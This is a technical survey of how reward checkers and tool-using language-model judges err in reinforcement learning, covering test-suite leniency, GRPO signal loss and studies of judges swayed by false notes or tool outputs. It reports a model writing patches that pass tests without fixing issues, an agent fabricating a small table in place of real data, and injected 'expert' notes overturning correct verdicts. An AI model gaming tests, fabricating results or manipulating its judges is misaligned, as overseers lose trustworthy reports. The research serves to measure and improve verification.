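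The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer that it could parse, but it crashed on the other 12.7%. Fixing those crashes requires changing the parser rather than the comparison. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs on which a checker returns a verdict. Without coverage, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have no false accepts.

The cascade's false accepts come from its numerical comparison. It accepts an answer $a$ if it is within 0.01% of the reference $r$:

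$$|a - r| \le 10^{-4}\,|r|$$

When $a$ is off by one, the left side is 1, and the right side reaches 1 when $r$ is 10,000. The cascade rejected every off-by-one answer when $r$ was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when $r$ was 10,000 or more. If Velmora had 24,310 inhabitants, an answer of 24,311 would pass. The overall acceptance rate, 16.0% of 1,287 off-by-one answers, does not show this threshold. A judge that writes its own comparison could easily repeat the mistake, because the `isclose` function in NumPy, a popular Python library, has a default relative tolerance that accepts off-by-one answers from about 100,000 upwards.

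The acceptance rates in the table aren't estimates of how often these checkers would reject right answers in training, because real policies don't produce all the rewrites equally often. The audit also scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting its design covers, so the four rates come from somewhat different sets of answers. But studies of real model outputs also find many false rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which a checker rejected 10.4% of right answers to a standard set of problems, and another in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right.

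In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) used fuzzing, which means feeding software large numbers of unusual inputs to find bugs. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for mathematical answers, tool calls in a structured format, and code, along with a strict version of each. Typical bugs were taking any number in the response as the final answer and treating printed text as proof that a program works. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of wrong answers for mathematics, 87% for tool calls and 56% for code, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray chose both the bugs and the wrong answers, so these figures show how much damage short, realistic mistakes can do, but not how common they are.

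Ray also ran some of the same cases through existing software. math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, and in all ten the text contained the right number but no properly marked final answer. Whether these are false accepts depends on how strictly the task requires that marking. jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but its coverage was also zero because it couldn't parse any of them, so it never checked their content.

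### Fixed test suites for code

A test suite can be too strict, too lenient, or both. OpenAI had software engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. OpenAI chose these tasks because they were hard for a strong model, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. It is at least about 16%, since the review found 82 flawed tasks and the benchmark has 500.

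OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named low coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of tasks, but a review by AI agents found it in only 4.1%. Lenient tests may be harder to notice because they don't make a good answer fail.

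Rajan searched for lenient tests by having a language model try to write patches that would pass a task's tests without properly fixing the issue. Each passing patch was then run and compared with the reference fix. On 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. Gupta and Joshi give this rate as 28.5%, from an earlier version of the paper that counted 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the only patches that passed were correct fixes.

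With a stronger attacking model, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs. Both attackers had access to the tests and an excerpt from the reference fix, which a policy in training normally wouldn't have. Without the excerpt, the stronger attacker succeeded on 32.0% of tasks. Some of the patches may be acceptable, because they differ from the reference only in situations the issue doesn't mention. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs the issue describes, the rates with the excerpt fell to 8.2% and 21.8%.

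All of these figures are shares of tasks on which at least one wrong patch can pass, so they don't measure how often ordinary wrong answers pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were wrong. Rajan found a similar share in data already used to train a coding model. Of 873 patches that passed their tests but differed from the reference fix, 19.4% behaved differently on a case that the issue describes, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong. These percentages leave out the wrong answers that the tests caught, so they aren't false accept rates in the sense of $\rho^+$, which is a share of all wrong answers.

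### Judges that write their own tests

Tests written by a model may reject the right answer. In Rajan's audit, 65 of the 105 new tests that ran to a result (61.9%) failed on the known correct fix. A closer look at a few failures found ordinary programming errors, such as a wrong import path, a repeated argument, and an assertion that contradicted the documentation. The model was trying to make lenient test suites stricter, but without the gate it would often have replaced false accepts with false rejects.

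Having another model read the tests didn't reliably show whether they worked. Rajan had a judge model assess whether each test would block the wrong patch it was written for, then ran the tests. Of the 61 "yes" verdicts that could be checked, 30 were wrong. In 14 of those cases the test failed both the right fix and the wrong patch, and in 16 it passed both. In one run, the judge marked seven of eight lenient tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

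*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) examines 435 failures by systems that write tests to reproduce reported bugs. Mechanical and implementation errors were the most common. One test never started because the installed version of pytest didn't recognise a command-line option, and another referred to a file that didn't exist. Other tests ran normally but checked the wrong thing, such as one that looked only for an empty list. The study used two small models, and the one with stronger reasoning made fewer technical mistakes, so the best current models would presumably do better.

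A test that runs but checks the wrong thing is harder to catch than one that crashes. When Xu and colleagues train their judge, they reward its tool use only if its code runs without errors and it makes no more than three calls. This discourages crashes, but a test with the wrong expected value can still meet both conditions.

The closest evidence on a complete judge comes from Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*. Their judge, ARBITER, reads a programming contest problem and a program, writes and runs its own tests, and decides whether the program is right. It never sees the official tests or a reference solution. On 630 programs for hard problems, a third of them right, 83.4% of the programs it accepted were right, and it accepted 67.3% of all the right ones. We can work out the false accept rate from these figures:

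$$\rho^+ = 0.673 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.834} - 1\right) \times \frac{210}{420} \approx 0.07$$

So ARBITER accepted about 7% of the wrong programs and failed to accept about 33% of the right ones. On 270 programs for easier problems, the same calculation gives about 1% and 15%. These rates cover the whole judgement, including reasoning errors, so they don't isolate the effect of bad tests.

In one of its published runs, ARBITER judged a program for a problem involving a grid whose values can only increase. It compared the program with a simple solution of its own on 100,000 random inputs, then wrote a large input to measure the program's speed. That input broke the rule about increasing values, but ARBITER corrected it and rightly accepted the program. Without the correction, ARBITER could have rejected a right answer if the program had misbehaved on the illegal input.

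Deng and colleagues measured how often similar faults occur in the evidence ARBITER gives for its verdicts. When it rejects a program, it normally has to supply a short script that generates an input on which the program fails. On a set of programs with well-hidden bugs, 3.4% of the scripts from the model before training didn't run, and 11.0% of those that ran produced an illegal input. After training, the shares were 0.9% and 5.2%. All the programs in this set were faulty, so rejecting them was correct even when the script was bad. If a correct program were rejected with such a script, the verdict would be wrong too.

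Crashes can also hide an improvement in the judge. In one training run, the share of faulty programs that ARBITER wrongly accepted fell from 17.7% to 11.3%. But its responses also grew longer, and the share of faulty programs on which it ran out of time rose from 4.5% to 17.7%. Its overall verdict accuracy fell from 74.8% to 57.8%, which alone would suggest that it was getting worse at spotting bugs.

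## How far does a tool error move the reward?

A tool that is wrong one time in ten doesn't make its judge wrong one time in ten. The judge may disregard a wrong output, and it may also make a mistake when the output is right. Let $q$ be the chance that the tool's output points to the wrong verdict, $f$ the chance that the judge follows such an output, and $e$ the chance that the judge errs when the output is right. If the judge is right whenever it resists a wrong output, then

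$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) = qf + (1-q)e$$

With $q = 0.10$, $f = 0.9$ and $e = 0.03$, the total is 0.09 + 0.027, or 11.7%. Halving $q$ would lower the total to about 7.4%, and halving $f$ would lower it to 7.2%, so in this example a better search engine and a more sceptical judge would help about equally. Halving $e$ would lower the total by just over one percentage point.

The value of $q$ depends on the answers as well as the tool. Velmora's old website is a tool fault for every answer, but it still leads the judge to correctly reject 55, so that case doesn't count towards $q$. The assumption about resistance is generous, because a judge that ignores a bad page must rely on its memory. If that memory is wrong 30% of the time, the total rises from 11.7% to 12.0%. For a judge that resists half of all wrong outputs, the total rises from 7.7% to 9.2%.

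Neither $f$ nor $e$ is constant. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges altered reference answers and found that they often graded by their own beliefs instead. When the altered reference matched those beliefs, they followed it almost as well as the original. If tool outputs work the same way, $f$ will be high when a stale page matches a stale memory, as it does for Mayor Berg. Other evidence in the record can lower $f$. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, agents with complete evidence adopted a confident but wrong hint in only 9.1% of cases.

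*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) describes a judge that uses tools to check chess commentary but still misreads correct outputs or picks the wrong evidence. Experts agreed with 83% to 94% of its rejections but only 14% to 57% of its acceptances. These shares depend partly on how many of the claims were false, but a single error rate $e$ would clearly hide the difference between rejections and acceptances.

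### When is the tool worth using?

Let $m$ be the judge's error rate without tools. The tool reduces errors if $qf + (1-q)e < m$. When $f$ is greater than $e$, we can rearrange this into a limit on how often the tool may mislead:

$$q < \frac{m-e}{f-e}$$

With the same $f$ and $e$ as before, a judge that errs 20% of the time from memory benefits from the tool as long as $q$ is below 19.5%. If the judge errs 10% of the time from memory, the limit is 8%, so a tool with $q$ at 10% would make it less accurate.

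Search improved accuracy in all 32 combinations of judge, question set and answering model that Badshah and colleagues tested, so the judges were all within this limit on average. The size of the gain varied widely. With search, the same 8-billion-parameter judge went from 44% to 88% on one combination and from 78% to 81% on another. Each extra percentage point of misleading results ($q$) adds $f - e$ points of error, or 0.87 in our example. At that rate, an increase in $q$ of about 3.4 points would wipe out the smaller gain, and an increase of about 50 points would wipe out the larger one.

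These are averages, and the condition can hold for one kind of question and fail for another. It is most likely to fail for settled facts, where the judge's memory is good and $m$ is low.

### Answers with many claims

A long answer may need many verdicts, and the reward depends on how the trainer combines them. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, all true, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise. If the errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly fails this answer is

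$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

An average score would fall only from 100% to 95%. For the all-or-nothing reward to wrongly fail no more than 5% of such answers, the judge could reject only about one true claim in 400.

The 64% figure assumes that the judge's errors on the 20 claims are independent. If a single failed search instead made the judge reject all 20 claims at once, and this happened 5% of the time, the all-or-nothing reward would fail only 5% of these answers. Claims about one person often depend on the same few pages, so the real figure is probably between 5% and 64%.

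A 64% failure rate is also less harmful than it sounds, because group-relative training compares answers with each other. Suppose half the answers in a large group are flawless, half contain one false claim among 20, and the judge accepts 10% of false claims. Under the all-or-nothing reward, about 36% of the flawless answers pass, compared with 4% of the flawed ones. Under the average score, flawless answers get about 95% and flawed ones about 91%. This gap is much smaller, but the trainer divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is also much smaller. After that division, the average reward for flawless answers is about 0.8 higher than for flawed ones under either method.

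The all-or-nothing reward can also leave the model nothing to learn from. In a group of eight answers, four of them flawless, all eight fail about one time in seven. The reward also favours short answers, since an answer whose claims are all true would pass 49% of the time with 14 claims but only 21% with 30.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained policies with an all-or-nothing reward based on web pages. Their judge checks the whole answer at once for contradictions, so the calculation for 20 separate claims doesn't apply to it directly. Training shortened the policy's biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy had mostly dropped false claims, so false rejects can't explain much of the shortening.

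Chen and colleagues also trained a policy on an averaged score. On two sets of long answers, the average share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 40.6% with the averaged one. The averaged reward also lowered general answer quality more, partly because the policy learned to write vague statements that were trivially true. An all-or-nothing reward can evidently work despite its false rejects, but this wasn't a clean test of how to combine verdicts because the two rewards check claims differently.

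### How much of the training signal survives?

For training, we need to know how well the rewards separate right answers from wrong ones. With $\rho^+$ for the false accept rate and $\rho^-$ for the false reject rate, define

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1, a judge that ignores the answer has a $J$ of 0, and a negative $J$ means wrong answers get rewarded more often than right ones. If the 11.7% error rate applied equally to right and wrong answers, $J$ would be about 0.77.

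Suppose errors are random, meaning that their chance depends only on whether the answer is right. Right answers then earn $1 - \rho^-$ on average and wrong ones earn $\rho^+$, so the difference between them is $J$. In a large group where a share $p$ of the answers is right, the mean reward is $\rho^+ + Jp$. Subtracting this mean leaves

$$\text{right answers: } (1-p)J, \qquad \text{wrong answers: } -pJ$$

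A perfect judge would give $1-p$ and $-p$, and random errors shrink both by the factor $J$. The subtraction removes the extra reward that false accepts add to every answer's score.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested a judge that used an answer key to grade answers to questions about solar cells. The judge accepted 10.3% of wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of right ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.73. Only 20.4% of the answers were right, but the judge accepted 25.2%, which matches $\rho^+ + Jp$. If these grades were used as rewards, the mean reward would be too high, but the signal would be about a quarter weaker.

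GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors change too. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the full factor is $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the correct rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ is that of the judge's rewards. The paper also reports measured error rates for three reward models. The table lists these models with the solar-cell judge and ARBITER, the code judge from the previous section, and shows the factor for each on a hard question where one answer in ten is right.

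| System | False accepts | False rejects | $J$ | Signal left on the hard question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar-cell judge with answer key | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.73 | 58% |
| ARBITER, harder programs | 7% | 33% | 0.60 | 54% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 65% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | 31% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 | 14% |

ARBITER and AceMath have nearly the same $J$, but AceMath keeps more of the signal because it has fewer false accepts. Out of 100 answers to the hard question, ARBITER would accept about seven of the ten right ones and six of the 90 wrong ones. AceMath would accept six right ones and two wrong ones. The rates for the three reward models come from a test in which El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong answers by altering right ones, so a policy's own mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

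Better evidence can raise $J$ even if one of the error rates gets worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge that flags errors in text, with and without the source article. Giving the judge the article cut the share of correct sentences it flagged from 80% to 31%, but raised the share of incorrect sentences it missed from 7% to about 15%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect sentences, rose from 0.565 to 0.769. $J$ is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it rose from 0.13 to 0.54.

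In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use $J$ to predict where training ends up. In their model, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero whenever $J$ is positive, so random errors slow learning but don't change the final result. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. But many trainers add a penalty for moving far from the original policy, and both Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues show that a weaker signal then lowers the final accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* also found that more computation didn't close the accuracy gap in training runs with injected errors.

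### One group of eight answers

Within a group, the effect of an error depends on which answers the judge scores wrongly. Suppose the policy answers the Velmora question eight times, with four answers of 54 (right), two of 61 and two of 55. The table shows the advantages when the judge makes no mistakes and when it makes each of three kinds of mistake.

| What happens | Answers of 54 | Answers of 61 | Answers of 55 |
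|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | +1 each | −1 each | −1 each |
| Outage, all eight score 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stale page leads the judge to reject two right answers | two at +1.73, two at −0.58 | −0.58 each | −0.58 each |
| Judge uses the stale page for all eight | −0.58 each | +1.73 each | −0.58 each |

The outage wastes the group but doesn't push the policy. In the third row, two of the eight rewards are 1, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two rejected right answers get $(0 - 0.25)/0.43 = -0.58$, the same as the wrong answers, and training makes all six less likely. The right answers still get +0.58 on average, so the group as a whole pushes the policy the right way, but only 58% as strongly as before. The formula $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$ gives the same figure with $J = 0.5$ for this group.

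Whether the third row does lasting harm depends on why the judge rejected those two answers. If it was chance, the next errors will fall on other right answers, and the effects will average out. But if the search query includes words from the answer, and any mention of the mayor's predecessor brings up the old website, training will consistently penalize right answers that mention the predecessor, and the policy will learn to leave the predecessor out.

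In the last row, the judge rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.5 for this question. An average over many questions can hide this. If $J$ were 0.9 on nine questions out of ten and −0.5 on the tenth, the average would be 0.76, about the same as for the judge that errs at random 11.7% of the time. Random errors would slow learning on every question, while the other judge would teach the model wrong answers on a tenth of them.

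Real errors cluster on particular questions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured how often the tests for each coding task accepted wrong programs. These rates correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between model families, so the same tasks tended to have weak tests whichever model wrote the programs. The average $J$ was still positive, and wrong programs didn't become more common during training.

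### One search for the whole group

A trainer can run a new search for each answer or use one set of results for the whole group. Sharing results saves money and removes some errors. For example, a timeout in one search can no longer give two identical answers different rewards. If the query comes from the question alone, the policy also can't influence the results through its wording.

Some shared errors do little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* analyses a judge that, at random, rejects every right answer in some groups and, independently, accepts every wrong answer in some groups. If each error has a probability of 11.7%, the advantages stay intact in 78% of groups, vanish in 21%, and reverse in 1.4%. On average, the signal shrinks by the factor $J$, as before. Random errors in judging individual answers can instead change the ranking within a group, and they did somewhat more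 damage in the paper's few training runs with injected errors.

A stale page is different because it favours one answer over another. With separate searches, some might find the new website, and some answers of 54 would get their reward, but none do if a shared search returns only the old page. Sharing therefore turns an occasional error into one that affects every answer in the group, and if the trainer saves the results, the error returns whenever the question comes up again.

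Chen and colleagues save their search results this way. Before training, they search Google once for each question, using a reference response as the query, and keep up to ten pages. During training, the system picks the eight passages that best match each answer. The policy's answers can affect which passages the judge reads, but they can't add new pages. If all the saved pages are irrelevant, a judge that looks only for contradictions will give every answer the maximum score, and the group will have no effect, as in an outage.

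Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how strongly checker errors cluster within groups. The study used 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics questions, all from one small policy, and fixed rule-based checkers instead of tool-using judges. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.56. For a group of $G$ answers with correlation $c$, the number of independent answers that would carry as much information about the errors is

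$$G_{\text{eff}} = \frac{G}{1 + (G-1)c}$$

Tool errors on answers to the same question are correlated, so eight answers average them out only as well as 1.70 independent answers would. Sampling 64 answers per question would raise that number only to 1.86, so larger groups would help little. The correlation was near zero for answers with unit labels and 0.09 for those with stray spaces, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

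Part of the 0.53 may come from differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose the checker made no errors on half the questions and erred on 70% of answers to the other half, independently each time. The correlation across all groups would be 0.54, even though no error made another more likely on the same question. Xin didn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of errors making others more likely, and inferred the errors from the rule checkers' verdicts instead of human labels. The 0.53 is still a reason not to assume that errors will cancel out within a group, but it doesn't show that one error causes others in its group.

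## Do language-model judges notice when a tool or source is wrong?

A wrong tool output does damage only if the judge follows it, so the damage depends heavily on $f$, the chance that the judge does. Researchers have studied this by giving false information to models not specially trained to resist it. The models often followed a false source over good evidence of their own. In other tests, they rejected sources they should have followed.

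### A false note against the judge's own evidence

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on work by other AI agents, such as reorganising files, fixing bugs and answering questions from the web. The judges could read the full record of the agent's steps and use tools to check the result. Separate automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts. Each judge graded about 980 pieces of work from five datasets, three times each, and the majority verdict counted.

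The researchers then repeated the grading with one sentence added to the judge's instructions. It stated that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached a verdict, always the opposite of the judge's original one. The added sentence was therefore false whenever the judge had been right. The harmful flip rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong. The overall rates below are calculated from the published counts.

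| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 36% to 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 6% to 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 12% to 77% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 3% to 27% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" fits the overall rate for Opus 4.7, which was the most accurate judge without the note. The 77% comes from only 47 database tasks. Some verdicts would have changed on a rerun even without the note, because one changed vote can reverse a two-to-one majority, but this can't explain most of the flips. A much weaker note, from someone who admitted to only skimming the work, overturned 8% of correct verdicts across all the judges, compared with 26% for the expert's note.

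To find out how the judges went wrong, Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compare each overturned verdict with the same judge's run without the note. They sorted the flips into three failure modes:

- **Over-trust:** The judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and failed the work.
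- **Hallucination:** The judge invents evidence or a requirement. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed it because the real test would supposedly look in a different folder.
- **Under-investigation:** The judge stops too early. An agent that should have analysed a database of 300,024 employees had made up a table of 12 instead. Without a note, the judge discovered this in the course of 30 tool calls and rated the work 25% complete. With a note claiming success, it stopped after 11 calls and gave a rating of 95%.

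Over-trust accounted for 75% of harmful flips for Opus 4.7 and 67% for Sonnet 4.6, while the two open-weight judges had a more even mix. More investigation didn't seem to protect the Claude judges, whose flip rates rose slightly with the number of turns they took (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23). This doesn't show that investigating does harm, because difficult cases probably take longer and are also easier to overturn.

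The note was part of the judge's instructions rather than a tool output, so these results apply to tool faults only by analogy. When the researchers instead placed the note partway through the record of the agent's work, it had about half the effect. Tool outputs also appear there, so we might expect a false one to have less influence than a false instruction.

### What a warning costs

Brown and colleagues also tried adding a one-line warning that any earlier review might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. On Sonnet 4.6, the warning cut harmful flips from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful flips, in which the note corrects a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. These starting rates differ from the 11% and 33% in the main experiment for this judge, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each criterion lowered harmful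 flips only to 16%.

Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on who tends to be right when the judge and the note disagree. Let $w$ be the share of disagreements in which the judge is right. The warning prevents 13 percentage points of harmful flips and loses 18 points of helpful ones, so it raises accuracy if

$$0.13\,w > 0.18\,(1-w), \qquad \text{that is, if } w > 0.58$$

In the experiment, the judge was right in about 75% of the disagreements, so the warning helped overall. But suppose a judge's memory is right 70% of the time, a search tool is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They would disagree about whether a claim is true in 34% of cases, and the judge would be right in only 21% of those (0.07/0.34). A warning that had the same effect on tool outputs would make this judge less accurate.

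Losing some of the helpful flips may not matter much. Across the four judges, only about a third of helpful flips came from a useful new check that the note prompted. In the rest, the judge reweighed evidence it already had or adopted the note's verdict, which happened to be right.

### A lookup with missing entries

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) uses false information that looks much more like a tool output. Its judges checked whether an answer cited a document still in force. The documents were internet standards, known as RFCs, whose publisher records which ones replace which. The judge saw the title, date and abstract of both the old and new documents, usually with a line headed as a lookup in an amendment record.

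The researchers deleted 24 of 48 replacements from the record, so the lookup reported 24 replaced documents as still in force. A judge got credit for catching an outdated citation only if it gave the right reason. The table shows how many of the 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Labelled as an unverified note | With a warning about gaps |
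|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and each usually accepted the outdated citation without comment. Gemini accepted RFC 1142 as current when the record listed it as in force, even though one of the newer documents is titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic". A second random choice of deletions produced the same kind of drop for all four judges.

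The wording "no replacement recorded" is true, but it helped little. It is like a search that finds nothing, and the judges apparently took the missing entry as evidence that no replacement existed, even with the replacement in front of them.

Labelling the record as unverified, or warning about its gaps, brought three of the judges back to roughly the level they reached without it. (Claude's recovery was too small to be statistically significant.) But their false alarms also returned. Shah and colleagues included 48 answers that cited a document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to eight of these without the record, none with it, and ten when it was labelled unverified. The record was correct in all 48 cases, so a judge that checked it against the documents each time would have had no reason to object more often. These judges seem to have switched from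 relying on the record to relying on the documents. If they had only given the record less weight, they should have kept more of its benefit.

The judges' original trust was understandable, because nothing in the prompt suggested that the record had gaps, and with a complete record they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The test also covers only one collection of documents, in which a replacement often has nearly the same title and abstract as the original.

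### Seeing a conflict and ruling anyway

A judge that accepts a false record may have missed its conflict with the evidence, or noticed the conflict but had no way to report it. When Shah and colleagues added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of reasons a judge could give, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations. The other three judges used it three times or fewer.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied a more general version of this problem. Judges received 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence, and could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough information". The instructions explained when to choose "conflicting", forbade picking a side in such cases and gave three examples. A panel of three judges still picked a side on 28 of the claims (18.7%), and four judges tested individually did so on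 21.3% to 48.0% of them.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. Many readers would probably find that verdict reasonable, and nobody has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the rates are best taken as rough.

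A follow-up test makes it less likely that the judges had overlooked the conflict. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked them whether the evidence was substantially two-sided. Two judges gave answers reliable enough to use. They classified the evidence as two-sided for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side, compared with less than 12% of those on which picking a side was correct. In the over-trust cases in *Grounded but Not Immune*, the judge's reasoning similarly contains the necessary information, but the verdict doesn't reflect it.

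### When the tool itself returns something false

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models as question-answering agents, not as judges. The agents used web search, a code executor and a second language model that summarised documents. The researchers altered actual outputs from these tools, changing only the part that mattered to the answer. For instance, search results about the current German chancellor would name Olaf Scholz, who no longer holds the office.

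The adoption rate is the share of runs with false tool output in which the agent's final answer included the false content. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions that the model usually got right without the tool.

| False output | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search, plausible or formerly correct answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Code executor, result wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
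| Summary with its main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |

These are averages over all 14 models. In a smaller search test, four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the false answers and had override rates of 33% to 40%. Adopting a false answer isn't always a reasoning mistake, since models search to learn things they don't know. Each question also had one fixed false answer, so searching again would tend to return it. The override rates are harder to excuse. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results.

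Some agents adopted false tool results even though they had noticed a conflict. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted a false result from the code executor, and their reasoning contained the correct value in 73% and 64% of those runs. Across all the models, only 4.2% of final answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning. If a judge behaved this way, its doubts would not show in the reward.

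In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) come closest to testing a judge with a faulty tool. They asked models to decide whether a piece of code was vulnerable, and supplied notes from a program that analyses code without running it. Some notes claimed that a missing safety check was present in vulnerable code (false assurances), and others claimed that an existing check was missing from repaired code (false alarms).

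One model, deepseek-chat, detected 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%. The model disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers but a false assurance in only 28%. Liu and Gao suggest that the model looks for something when told it is missing and stops looking when told it is present. In a later test, false assurances significantly reduced detection for four of seven new models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations in the study.

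Part of this difference could be that it is harder to show that a check is absent than to find one that exists. But when Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim in a separate call, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it could identify most false claims, but it often didn't check them when making its overall judgement. Printing the line of code that contradicted the note made no difference. Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified raised accuracy by 18 points in one sample, but on new functions the gain was only 8 points and not statistically significant.

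In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the bias mostly ran the other way. On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success did. On web research tasks, for example, the rates were 53% and 14%. The difference may come from how specific the claims are. A model can quickly refute a false alarm about a particular line of code by checking that line. A note that the work left "some" requirements unmet gives the judge nothing definite to refute, and almost any work has something a judge could object to. If so, vague negative evidence will tend to cause false rejects and specific positive evidence will tend to cause false accepts, but no study has tested the two kinds side by side.

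### Overriding a source that the judge should follow

*Judging Against the Reference* found the opposite failure when it told judges to grade by a reference answer and then replaced that answer with a different one. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same general type. Most errors came from rejecting answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

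These judges were wrong to rely on their own knowledge only because the instructions told them to use the reference. If a tool returned a wrong result, the same behavior would protect the reward from that error. But it can also make the reward wrong when the tool is right and the judge's knowledge is outdated. In the Velmora example, a judge whose training data lists Tomas Berg as mayor could see Ana Ruiz's name on the town's current website and still reject the correct answer of 54.

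These results agree better with the high adoption rates that Yang and colleagues found once we take plausibility into account. The random replacements were often absurd, such as naming someone who isn't a footballer as the best goalkeeper. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions fell only to 77.1%. Similarly, the search agents adopted 68.0% of plausible false answers but only 12.6% of unrelated ones, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor. In both studies, models mostly followed plausible information and were much more likely to reject what was obviously odd. Unfortunately, a stale search result is usually plausible because it used to be true.

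### What makes a judge follow or resist?

Prior knowledge affects whether a judge accepts a wrong source. The judges in *Judging Against the Reference* resisted altered references most strongly on stable facts and least on fast-changing ones. Yang and colleagues' agents also adopted false search results more often when the facts changed quickly. A judge is therefore likely to accept both correct and false updates about recent events. Knowing the answer gives only partial protection, since the agents abandoned correct answers to more than half of the questions even when the facts never change.

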